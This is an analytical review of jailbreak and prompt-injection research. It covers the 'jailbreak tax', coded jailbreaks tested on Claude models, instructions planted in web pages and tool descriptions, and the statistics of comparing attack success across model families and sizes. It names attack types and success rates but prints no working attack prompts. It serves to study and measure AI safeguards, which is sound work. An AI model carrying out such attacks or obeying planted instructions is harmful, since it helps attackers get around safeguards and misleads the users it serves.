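It takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and even an expert can't tell whether the model would have done better without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They trained or instructed models to decline mathematics or biology, for example, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The questions had known answers, and the original model provided a baseline. They defined the tax as

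jailbreak tax = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀

where *A*₀ is the original model's accuracy and *A*₁ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it actually answered. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Leaving out refusals means that an attack doesn't look costly merely because it often fails.

The share of accuracy lost to a jailbreak, or its tax, ranged from almost nothing to 92% across the eight jailbreaks tested, and an attack's success rate did not predict its tax. More capable models did not have a lower tax either. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters lost similar shares of their accuracy under most attacks.

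### Anthropic's study of May 2026

Zhu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about capability. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used codes, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards, rather than from academic papers. The researchers tested five Claude models: Haiku 4.5, two versions of Sonnet (4 and 4.5) and two of Opus (4.5 and 4.6). They tested Opus 4.6 both without thinking and with thinking at maximum effort.

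A determined attacker would try several ways of asking, so they put each question in ten ways and kept the approach with the highest accuracy for each combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline. The loss is then

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

The average loss in accuracy across all the jailbreaks and benchmarks was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. The losses for the others, calculated from the published accuracies, were about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 without thinking. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then the average accuracy with one.

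| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
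| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

Most of the loss for Opus comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four benchmarks, the loss averages only 3.5%. CloningScenarios is also a small test, probably with 33 questions, since the accuracies without a jailbreak are all multiples of 1/33.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with thinking on and off shows the effect of thinking within a single model. On GPQA Diamond, turning thinking on raised accuracy under jailbreaks from 70.9% to 87.3% and cut the relative loss from 17% to 6%. This is good evidence that reasoning itself improves answers under attack. On CloningScenarios, thinking also raised accuracy under jailbreaks, from 62.7% to 73.2%, but the relative loss grew from 17% to 25% because accuracy without a jailbreak rose even more. An attacker would still prefer to have thinking on, since it gives more correct answers.

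### Why codes cost weak models most

Role-play and other jailbreaks that don't use a code caused a large loss of ability only in the weakest model. The loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed in single digits for the stronger models. The loss from complex codes shrank more gradually, and a few codes remained difficult for every model.

Decoding explains much of this difference. Zhu and colleagues audited responses to GPQA Diamond questions from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and a measure of accuracy they call "task precision". Differences in decoding therefore statistically account for about 63% of the variation in accuracy (0.793 squared).

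That doesn't mean failed decoding *caused* 63% of the lost accuracy. Opus 4.5 is better than Haiku 4.5 at both decoding and science, which would produce some correlation across models even if the two skills were unrelated. A difficult code may also make a question harder to think about, even when the model decodes it correctly. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models reason badly when they have to write their steps in code, even if they can translate the code accurately.

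A rough calculation shows how much failed decoding could matter. WMDP Bio questions have four options, so a model that can't read the question should still get about 25% right by guessing. Suppose Haiku answered with its usual accuracy of 82.2% whenever it understood a question, and guessed otherwise. It would then need to understand only 53% of the questions to reach the accuracy it had under jailbreaks:

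0.53 × 82.2% + 0.47 × 25% ≈ 55%

Haiku also lost accuracy on jailbreaks without a code, so this can't be the full explanation. But the calculation shows that correct guesses hide part of the loss. Haiku lost 33% of its accuracy on this benchmark but 47% of its advantage over guessing, while Opus at maximum thinking lost 2% and 3%. The gap between weak and strong models is therefore probably wider than the published losses suggest.

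### Reasoning suffers more than recall

Once a model can decode the input, the accuracy it loses depends more on the kind of question. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needs by comparing models' immediate answers with their best answers after reasoning, without any jailbreak. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests knowledge, and by 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Under jailbreaks, the models lost an average of 12.0% of their accuracy on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

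One possible reason is that small errors compound. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. Accuracy then falls by about 2% on a one-step question, but on a ten-step question it falls from 90% to 74%, a relative loss of about 18%. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that handling the jailbreak competes with the task for the model's capacity, much as in the overload explanation of why models fail to refuse. They did not test either mechanism.

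The link between a benchmark's need for reasoning and the accuracy lost to jailbreaks is suggestive at best, because it rests on five benchmarks that differ in many other ways. The rank correlation was 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without thinking, but only 0.30 for Haiku, which probably failed at decoding before the type of question could matter. ProtocolQA needs more reasoning than WMDP Bio, yet its average loss was slightly smaller. CloningScenarios had the largest average loss, but its questions are also very long. The median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with 1,300 to 2,200 on the other benchmarks. Across the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more tokens generally reduced accuracy more.

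Nikolić and colleagues had found no such pattern in mathematics. For two of their most damaging attacks, the jailbreak tax was highest on school problems rather than competition problems. If errors compound during reasoning, the loss should be larger on harder problems, although difficulty isn't quite the same as the need for reasoning.

### What "resilient" means here

Zhu and colleagues describe more capable models as "more resilient to jailbreaking", meaning that these models keep more of their abilities when jailbroken, not that they are harder to jailbreak. This resilience helps the attacker and is bad for safety.

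The accuracy figures show that a successful attack gets more competent answers from a stronger model. They don't show whether attacks succeed more often, because the benchmark questions were harmless and so couldn't test how often models comply with harmful requests. Of the three steps, stronger models were better at decoding and answering competently, but they could have been more or less likely to comply.

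On GPQA Diamond, Opus at maximum thinking gave 2.2 times as many correct answers under jailbreaks as Haiku did. If the same ratio held for harmful requests, Opus would give an attacker fewer correct answers than Haiku only if its compliance rate on the requests it understood were less than 45% of Haiku's. Safety training might well achieve that. In Handa and colleagues' tests with layered codes, the gap in compliance between GPT-5 and GPT-4o was wider than that.

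The factor of 2.2 has two parts. Opus was 1.4 times as accurate as Haiku without a jailbreak, and it kept 94% of its accuracy under one, compared with 61% for Haiku. So a stronger model would give an attacker better answers even if jailbreaks reduced every model's accuracy by the same proportion. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* provides evidence of this from Llama-3 models. It removed their safeguards instead of working around them with jailbreaks, and found that dangerous capabilities increased with model size.

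Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case for a frontier model (the developer's argument that the model is safe to release) should not count on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse. That seems right for the attacks they studied. A developer who assumed that Opus 4.6 would lose a third of its ability because an older model had would badly underestimate what an attacker could get from it.

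### How far the result carries

All the models came from one company. In the closest comparison from another family, Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama 3.1 models did not have a lower tax. Differences between the attacks may explain the disagreement. The attack with the highest tax in Nikolić and colleagues' study used another language model to rewrite the prompt, and even a very capable target can't recover information lost in the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes, and a model that is good enough at decoding can usually recover the question from these.

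The two studies also measured different things. Nikolić and colleagues counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, while Zhu and colleagues counted every question, so a response with no answer lowered their accuracy figure. Better decoding can reduce the number of such responses without improving the remaining answers. Testing the same attacks on both model families, with both measures, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models themselves.

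Another weakness is the use of multiple-choice questions, because choosing the right option is easier than writing a complete set of instructions, in which one wrong step can ruin the result. A model could keep nearly all its benchmark accuracy and still give an attacker a plan that fails. Zhu and colleagues also had to assume that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful requests.

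Their preliminary test of longer tasks suggests that the loss of ability may be much larger outside multiple-choice exams. They gave open-ended biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, working as an agent with tools. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks. But for the coded jailbreaks, they also asked the agent to keep using the code throughout, which it did only part of the time. The drop therefore reflects both the difficulty of the tasks and the difficulty of using the code, and a more skilled attacker might lose less performance.

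Even an accurate measure of the tax would not show how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, because that depends on what the attacker could already do. Anthropic tries to account for this in a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in 2026. One part of the score is "capability gain", or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The score is lower if only some of the outputs work and an expert has to pick them out. One of the examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

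## Comparing models fairly: family, size and safety training

Models differ at every step of a structured attack, often for reasons unrelated to how well they reason. A comparison that ignores those reasons can find a trend that doesn't exist. Suppose two companies each offer a small and a large model, and the same attack succeeds at these invented rates:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
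| Family A | 10% | 6% |
| Family B | 40% | 30% |

In both families the larger model is safer. But a researcher who tests only A's small model and B's large one will see attack success rise from 10% to 30%, and may conclude that size makes models vulnerable. That 20-point rise combines a 30-point increase from switching to family B with a 10-point decrease from moving to the larger model within B.

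Family is a confounder here because it affects the result and also differs between the models being compared. Testing all four models would help, and average attack success across them is 25% for the small models and 18% for the large ones. Running more prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Real data can mislead in the same way. *Weakest Link in the Chain* gives these average success rates for its three pairs of models:

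| Family | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39.1% | 34.9% | −4.2 points |
| Qwen | 38.8% | 39.1% | +0.3 points |
| Llama | 58.6% | 53.5% | −5.1 points |

Comparing DeepSeek's ordinary model with the Llama reasoning model would suggest that reasoning adds 14 points, while comparing the ordinary Llama model with DeepSeek's reasoning model would suggest that it removes 24. When both models come from the same family, the difference is never much more than five points.

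### What each kind of comparison can isolate

Before asking why two attack success rates differ, a researcher has to check that they measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a medical trial. A new drug isn't shown to be better if its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate. Similarly, comparing attack success rates requires comparable harmful goals, definitions of success and conditions for the attacker, and each rate has to be measured accurately.

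The choice of models then determines what a difference can mean. This table runs from the most controlled comparison to the least.

| Comparison | What it can isolate | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| One model at two reasoning settings | Reasoning while answering | The model that actually responds, the training of each mode, the length of the reply |
| A model and its reasoning-trained version | Reasoning training as a whole package | Safety examples, other training data, sometimes size |
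| Sizes within a family | Scale, with every ability that grows with it | Safety training at each size, compression of the larger models |
| Successive generations from one company | The overall change between releases | Nearly everything, including whether the developer had already seen the attack |
| Models from different companies | Nothing in particular | Everything, including filters outside the model |

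Comparing a model with its reasoning-trained version often doesn't isolate the effect of stronger reasoning, because the extra training also changes how the model handles harmful requests. A developer may add examples in which the model reasons about whether to answer, which could make it safer even if its general reasoning didn't improve. Or the developer may train it for so long on mathematics and code that it becomes less likely to refuse. To separate these effects, a developer would have to train several versions of one model, varying the reasoning data and the safety data independently.

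Comparisons between model generations have a different bias. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition whose organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but contestants had attacked 2.5 Pro and never 3 Pro, so some of the gap could reflect attacks that suited the older model.

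Tests of models from different companies may not measure the same thing. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) points out that tests of commercial models measure the security of a whole system, while tests of open models measure the model alone. The two most capable models in the paper ranked only 8th and 14th for security.

### Size within a family

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tested 18 kinds of attack against 33 models and defences. Comparing models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families, it found no link between size and attack success within a family, although earlier research had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. Attack success differed greatly between families.

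This result is more informative because they counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker wanted, even if it did it badly, so a small model couldn't look safe just by being incompetent. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they instead checked whether the model produced the text. Attacks using those requests succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text. Size therefore seemed to affect how well a model could do what an attacker wanted, but not how willing it was to try.

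Training made a much larger difference than size. One automated attack succeeded 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B, but only 5.9% against a 7-billion-parameter model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist that attack. The training also helped against other attacks, but less against those unlike the one used in training.

A more recent paper, *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), planted instructions in the data that five sizes of Qwen2.5 had to process. It found that size did matter within this family, but not in a simple way.

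| Parameters | Harmless tasks done correctly | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 75% | 32.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 37.1% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 47.0% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 42.5% |

The smallest model failed a quarter of the harmless tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may be incompetence. Incompetence can't easily explain the ten-point rise between 3 and 7 billion parameters, since both models did every harmless task correctly. The 4.5-point fall at 14 billion is less certain, because a difference that small on 480 prompts could well be chance, and Yu and colleagues had compressed the largest model to fit on a single graphics card. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and did equally well on the harmless tasks. Attacks on Llama succeeded 27.1% of the time, 20 points less than on that Qwen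 model. The most and least vulnerable Qwen models differed by 15 points.

The effect of size can reverse from one generation to the next. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, asked models questions about medical abstracts and about whether pieces of code were vulnerable. They then tried to turn correct answers into wrong ones by adding a usually true but misleading sentence to the evidence, testing up to ten such sentences one at a time. On code, this worked in 51.2% of cases for GPT-4.1 nano, 39.8% for mini and 82.8% for the full version, so the largest model was the most vulnerable. The largest was the least vulnerable for GPT-5.4, where the rates were 57.0%, 47.5% and 36.6% in the same order.

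In the competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. The more capable models had lower rates, but the organisers had turned thinking off for Opus and Sonnet and left it on for Haiku. Haiku's higher rate could therefore be due to lower capability, reasoning, or both. Comparing Opus with Sonnet is fairer because both ran without thinking.

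Across all 13 models, the correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, but the sample is too small to show whether more capable models are more or less vulnerable. The 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a strong protective trend and a modest harmful one. The interval also assumes that the models are independent, but several came from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, which the organisers used to measure capability, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

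The 464 contestants could choose which models to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. These factors probably don't explain the biggest gaps between models. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and the organisers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate.

The effect of size can also depend on the input format. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) collected real injections from websites and had 13 models summarise 100 of the pages in four input formats. When the page was plain text, small models followed the planted instruction 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup showing that the instruction was invisible to human readers. When the markup remained, medium-sized and commercial models almost never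 followed the instruction.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. A quarter of the study's runs on raw pages failed, mainly because the pages were too long for some models, and a failed run can't count as a successful attack. Leaving out the failed runs would raise attack success on raw pages only from 0.2% to about 0.3%, still far below the 3.9% average for plain text. That correction may be too small, since the models that failed may also be the ones most likely to obey an attacker. The size groups also contained different model families, so the evidence that format matters is clearer than the evidence for why small models did worse.

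### Reasoning-trained models and their counterparts

Hu and colleagues also compared five reasoning-trained models with ordinary models of the same size. Three were versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The other two were from Microsoft's Phi-4 family. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate against the ordinary model first, then against the reasoning-trained one. In the last two columns, the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing how the model reacted.

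| Pair | Medicine, up to ten tries | Code, up to ten tries | Medicine, one try | Code, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1, 7B | 68.4% → 93.7% | 92.4% → 92.5% | 43.0% → 56.7% | 65.9% → 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 and R1, 14B | 49.8% → 70.6% | 90.0% → 98.9% | 27.9% → 36.4% | 68.8% → 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 and R1, 32B | 48.7% → 76.7% | 97.2% → 99.3% | 28.3% → 40.3% | 83.1% → 73.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 58.2% → 80.5% | 99.4% → 91.7% | — | — |
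| Phi-4 | 58.3% → 63.4% | 89.1% → 80.4% | — | — |

On medical questions, all five reasoning-trained models were easier to mislead than their counterparts. The gap for the R1 models was 20.8 to 28.0 points with ten tries, and they were still easier to mislead at all three sizes with one try. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning-trained models can be more vulnerable. On code, the Phi reasoning models were harder to mislead than their counterparts. The R1 models were at least as vulnerable as Qwen2.5 at every size with ten tries, but less vulnerable at two of the three sizes with one try.

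The code results with ten tries are hard to interpret. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, so a model could get 50% right by guessing, and the open models in the table scored only 50% to 60%. Many of the correct answers that the attack overturned were probably lucky guesses. Even without an attack, a model that guessed afresh on each try would give at least one wrong answer in ten tries 99.9% of the time.

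Another difficulty is that Hu and colleagues scored each model only on questions it had first answered correctly. The smallest R1 model got 47.5% of the medical questions right and its Qwen counterpart 59.4%, so the two faced attacks on different sets of questions. The models in each pair also differed in their training after pre-training, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The attack targets a model's judgement about evidence, not its willingness to refuse, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks.

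In contrast, *Breaking Agent Backbones* found that adding reasoning generally made models more secure. The exceptions were two of the smallest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, which became less secure as they reasoned more. If that pattern is general, studies could reach opposite conclusions about reasoning depending on whether they test small or large models.

The competition's organisers also reran the successful attacks on two versions of Kimi K2. The attacks succeeded 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it. Thinking may protect the model more than this difference shows, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against the thinking version and none against the other. But many of the attacks were variations on a few templates, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

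### The "Paradox of Capability"

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a much broader claim based on a much weaker comparison. They tested eight models from five developers by hiding malicious instructions in the descriptions that tell an agent how to use its tools. They concluded that the most capable models are often the most vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully, and called this the "Paradox of Capability".

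| Model | Developer | Attack success | User's own task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 81.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 72.3% | 98.0% |

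Liu and colleagues did not measure capability with an independent test. Their "five most capable models", on which attacks succeeded more than 89% of the time, are the five with the highest attack success rates. They describe GPT-4o as widely considered the best at reasoning, although it is not a reasoning model and DeepSeek R1 is.

They suggest that weaker models such as Qwen3 32B sometimes "failed safely" because they could not follow the attack's several steps. This is possible and would be an example of a capability threshold. But Qwen3 completed the user's own task 98.0% of the time, more often than any other model except GPT-4o. Giving it harmless instructions with the same number of steps would show whether it could have carried out the attack.

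DeepSeek V3 and R1 are the closest to a matched pair, since they share a size and architecture. R1's average attack success rate across the six risk categories was 5.2 points higher, almost entirely because of code injection, where the rate was 72% for V3 and 98% for R1. But Liu and colleagues also divide the attacks by whether the attacker added a new tool or altered a trusted one, and on that division R1 looks safer. Attacks through new tools succeeded 93.8% of the time on V3 and 87.5% on R1, while attacks through altered tools succeeded almost every time on both. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, because V3's average across the risk categories is lower than its rate for either kind of tool. The pair therefore doesn't show whether reasoning training raised or lowered attack success.

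### Which of these inputs needed heavy parsing?

None of this bears directly on structured attacks unless the models had to work to find the request, and mostly they did not.

| Study | Models compared | Heavy parsing needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Sizes within six families | Mostly not | No trend with size |
| Yu and colleagues | Five sizes of Qwen2.5 | Mostly not | Rises to 7 billion parameters, then may fall |
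| The 2026 competition | Three Claude models | Mostly not | More capable models safer, but thinking differed |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Groups of models by size | Some, on long pages with markup | Small models worst, especially on plain text |
| *Weakest Link in the Chain* | Three reasoning pairs | Mostly not | Small differences on average, large ones by attack |
| Hu and colleagues | Five reasoning pairs | No decoding, but careful inference | Worse on medicine, mixed on code |
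| Liu and colleagues | Eight unmatched models | No decoding, but several steps | No reliable trend |

Experiments that required heavy decoding have tended to compare unmatched models, as StructBreak did, or to test only one, as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet experiment with layered encoding did. So there is hardly any evidence on how matched models compare when inputs are hard to decode.

Results from plain inputs may not carry over to encoded ones. Yu and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded 85.1% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 when worded directly, but only 45.2% of the time in a common encoding. If the model failed to read some of the encoded instructions, better decoding could raise their success rate, which has more room to rise than the rate for plain instructions.

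### A sound test

The earlier design, which tests plain and structured requests with reasoning on and off, would also allow fair comparisons between models if it covered several model families. It would need several levels of difficulty, say three, because at a single level one model might be on the rising side of the curve and another on the falling side.

The decoding check on harmless text should require each model to act on the text as well as decode it, since Bin Safi's experiments suggest that a model may decode text without acting on it. Some of the text should also be impossible to guess.

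A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, could then separate the effects:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *family* + *request* + β*R* + γ*ₛ* + δ*ₛR*

Here *p* is the probability of a harmful response, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of its odds. *R* is 1 with reasoning on and 0 with it off. The family term accounts for some model families being more vulnerable than others, and the request term accounts for some requests being more likely to get a harmful response. For each level of structure *s*, γ*ₛ* is the effect of the structure without reasoning, and the interaction δ*ₛ* is how much that effect changes with reasoning on. Both γ*ₛ* and δ*ₛ* are zero for plain text. A study with several sizes per family would add a term for size.

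The effect of reasoning is β on plain requests and β + δ*ₛ* on structured ones. If reasoning makes models less safe in general, β should be positive. If it makes them worse at handling structured requests in particular, δ*ₛ* should be. Suppose β is −0.5 and δ*ₛ* is 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2 at the three levels:

| Input | Effect of reasoning on the log-odds | Odds of a harmful response multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
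| Plain text | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| Easy structure | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| Medium structure | +0.3 | 1.35 |
| Hard structure | +0.7 | 2.01 |

In this invented case, reasoning makes models less vulnerable to plain requests and easy structures but more vulnerable to harder ones. The interaction between reasoning and structure is positive at every level, even the easy one, where reasoning still helps overall. Researchers would therefore need to report the total effect of reasoning as well as the interaction.

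They should also report plain percentages, because an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the invented families at the start, the larger model lowers attack success by 4 percentage points in A and 10 in B, so size seems to help B more. But it lowers the odds of a successful attack by about 43% in A and 36% in B, so on that scale size seems to help A more.

A positive interaction could mean that reasoning helped the model decode more requests or that it made the model refuse less often. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the analysis on only the requests that the model decoded both with and without reasoning. Comparing all the requests decoded with reasoning against all those decoded without it would be unfair, because the first set would include harder requests. If the interaction disappears among the shared requests, better decoding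 is the likely cause, but if it remains, reasoning is probably weakening refusal.

A fair comparison also requires attackers to put equal effort into each model. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the success rate after one attempt and the success rate after many are different quantities. If every request has an independent 10% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts will succeed on about 65% of requests, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. But if one request in ten always works and the rest never do, ten attempts will succeed on only 10%. So researchers can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how success varies between requests. In a test by Chouldechova and colleagues, making a model's replies more random barely changed the average success rate per attempt over most of the range, but greatly changed how success was spread across prompts.

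A fixed set of attacks doesn't guarantee equal effort either. In the competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus. A test built only from attacks on weak models could therefore make a strong one look almost invulnerable. Researchers should search for new attacks against each model and at each setting, with the same number of attempts and the same human or software help. They should also use one set of requests to choose the best attacks and another to measure how often those attacks succeed. HarmBench reserves 410 of its 510 requests for the final test.

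### How many prompts and families?

Many of the studies discussed so far used 50 or 100 requests, which is too few for most comparisons between models. If an attack succeeds against one model on 20 of 50 requests (40%), the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 54%, which would include a second model's rate of 30%.

The number of prompts needed per model to distinguish two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is approximately

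*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30% and 40%, *p̄* is 0.35 and

*n* = [1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.671]² / 0.01 ≈ 356

A study with only 50 prompts per model has about an 18% chance of detecting that difference. An interaction is even harder to detect because it compares two differences. Researchers would need roughly 700 prompts in each of the four groups to show that reasoning changes attack success by ten points more on structured requests than on plain ones, with all rates near 35%.

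Sending the same requests to both models can reduce the number of requests needed. A paired comparison such as McNemar's test, which Yu and colleagues used, uses only the requests on which the two results differ. Suppose 15% of requests succeed only against the first model and 5% only against the second. The difference is again ten points, but about 155 requests sent to both models would be enough to detect it.

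Repeated or very similar prompts don't count as independent, however. Liu and colleagues ran each model 160 times, but on only 32 test cases, five times each. Yu and colleagues built their 480 prompts from 40 planted instructions, so each instruction appeared 12 times. If the results for one instruction had a correlation of 0.3, which is an assumption, the effective number of prompts would be

480 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) ≈ 112

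Testing more prompts doesn't make up for testing too few model families. If reasoning had no consistent effect and each family were equally likely to become more or less vulnerable, five families would all change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time, and six families about 3%. *Weakest Link in the Chain* included three families, and they didn't all change in the same direction.

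## Judging success: how scoring can create or hide a trend

Testing more prompts makes an attack success rate more precise, but it doesn't correct for a judge that counts the wrong thing. Some studies count an attack as successful if the model doesn't refuse, others only if it makes a real attempt to answer, and others only if the attacker could use the response. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* couldn't always reproduce published success rates, and gives these differing definitions as one reason.

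The definition matters for this debate because weak and strong models disappoint attackers in different ways. Suppose two invented models each receive 100 coded requests:

| Response | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | 60 |
| Off-topic reply | 50 | 2 |
| Attempt that wouldn't work | 30 | 8 |
| Usable harmful answer | 10 | 30 |

If success means the absence of a refusal, attacks succeed 90% of the time on the weak model and 40% on the strong one. If it means an attempt to answer, the rates are 40% and 38%. If it means a usable answer, they are 10% and 30%. The responses are the same in every case, but capability seems to protect the model under the first definition, make almost no difference under the second and make the model more dangerous under the third.

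Counting a model's attempts to answer is the best way to measure its willingness to help, while counting usable answers better measures the danger. Counting every reply except a refusal as a successful attack is hard to defend for coded attacks, because a model that can't read the request will often reply with nonsense.

Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a rule-based judge put attack success at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks instead, the rates were 64% and 36%.

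### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The researchers tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Three were small (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five were large (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). They chose the models by a fixed procedure based mainly on download counts.

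They started with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Every model received the requests in plain form and again after known jailbreaks had transformed them. The published results cover 11 jailbreaks, because the judge couldn't handle a twelfth. The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses to attacked requests

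The judge, an ensemble of language models, rated each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" is how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" is how much it helps someone carry it out. For nine kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale made the response unsafe, so a response that willingly complied could count as unsafe even if its instructions were useless. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counted.

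Across all the models, the attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. They had the largest effect on the requests that models were best at refusing. The rate rose from 1.56% (three responses out of 192) to 16.67% for requests about violent crime, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content.

The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If every model counts equally, the five large ones must have averaged roughly −0.5, so the small models account for the entire average increase. We would expect the opposite if capability generally made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

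It is weak evidence about size, though. Gemma 4 31B, which had a negative gap, is at the boundary of 31 billion parameters. Moving it to the small group would cut that group's mean gap from 21 points to less than 16. The researchers also chose the attacks' settings using three models, two of which had 7 and 9 billion parameters. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also in the final test, and one attack used a version of the same model to write its prompts. MLCommons acknowledges that this may have inflated Qwen's gap.

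Results also varied by type of attack. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and structured wrappers 32.8%. Encodings, direct attempts to override the model's instructions, and small changes to the text did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, one to four points above the overall rate for plain requests. A structured wrapper can leave the request in plain words, so the 32.8% doesn't necessarily measure structured attacks, if that means inputs the model has to decode. Encodings are closer to that definition, and they were among the less effective attacks.

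The researchers suggest the threshold argument as a possible reason, since the models may have failed to decode the requests rather than refused them. Comparing small and large models on the encoded requests would help test this, but MLCommons withheld results for individual models by type of attack.

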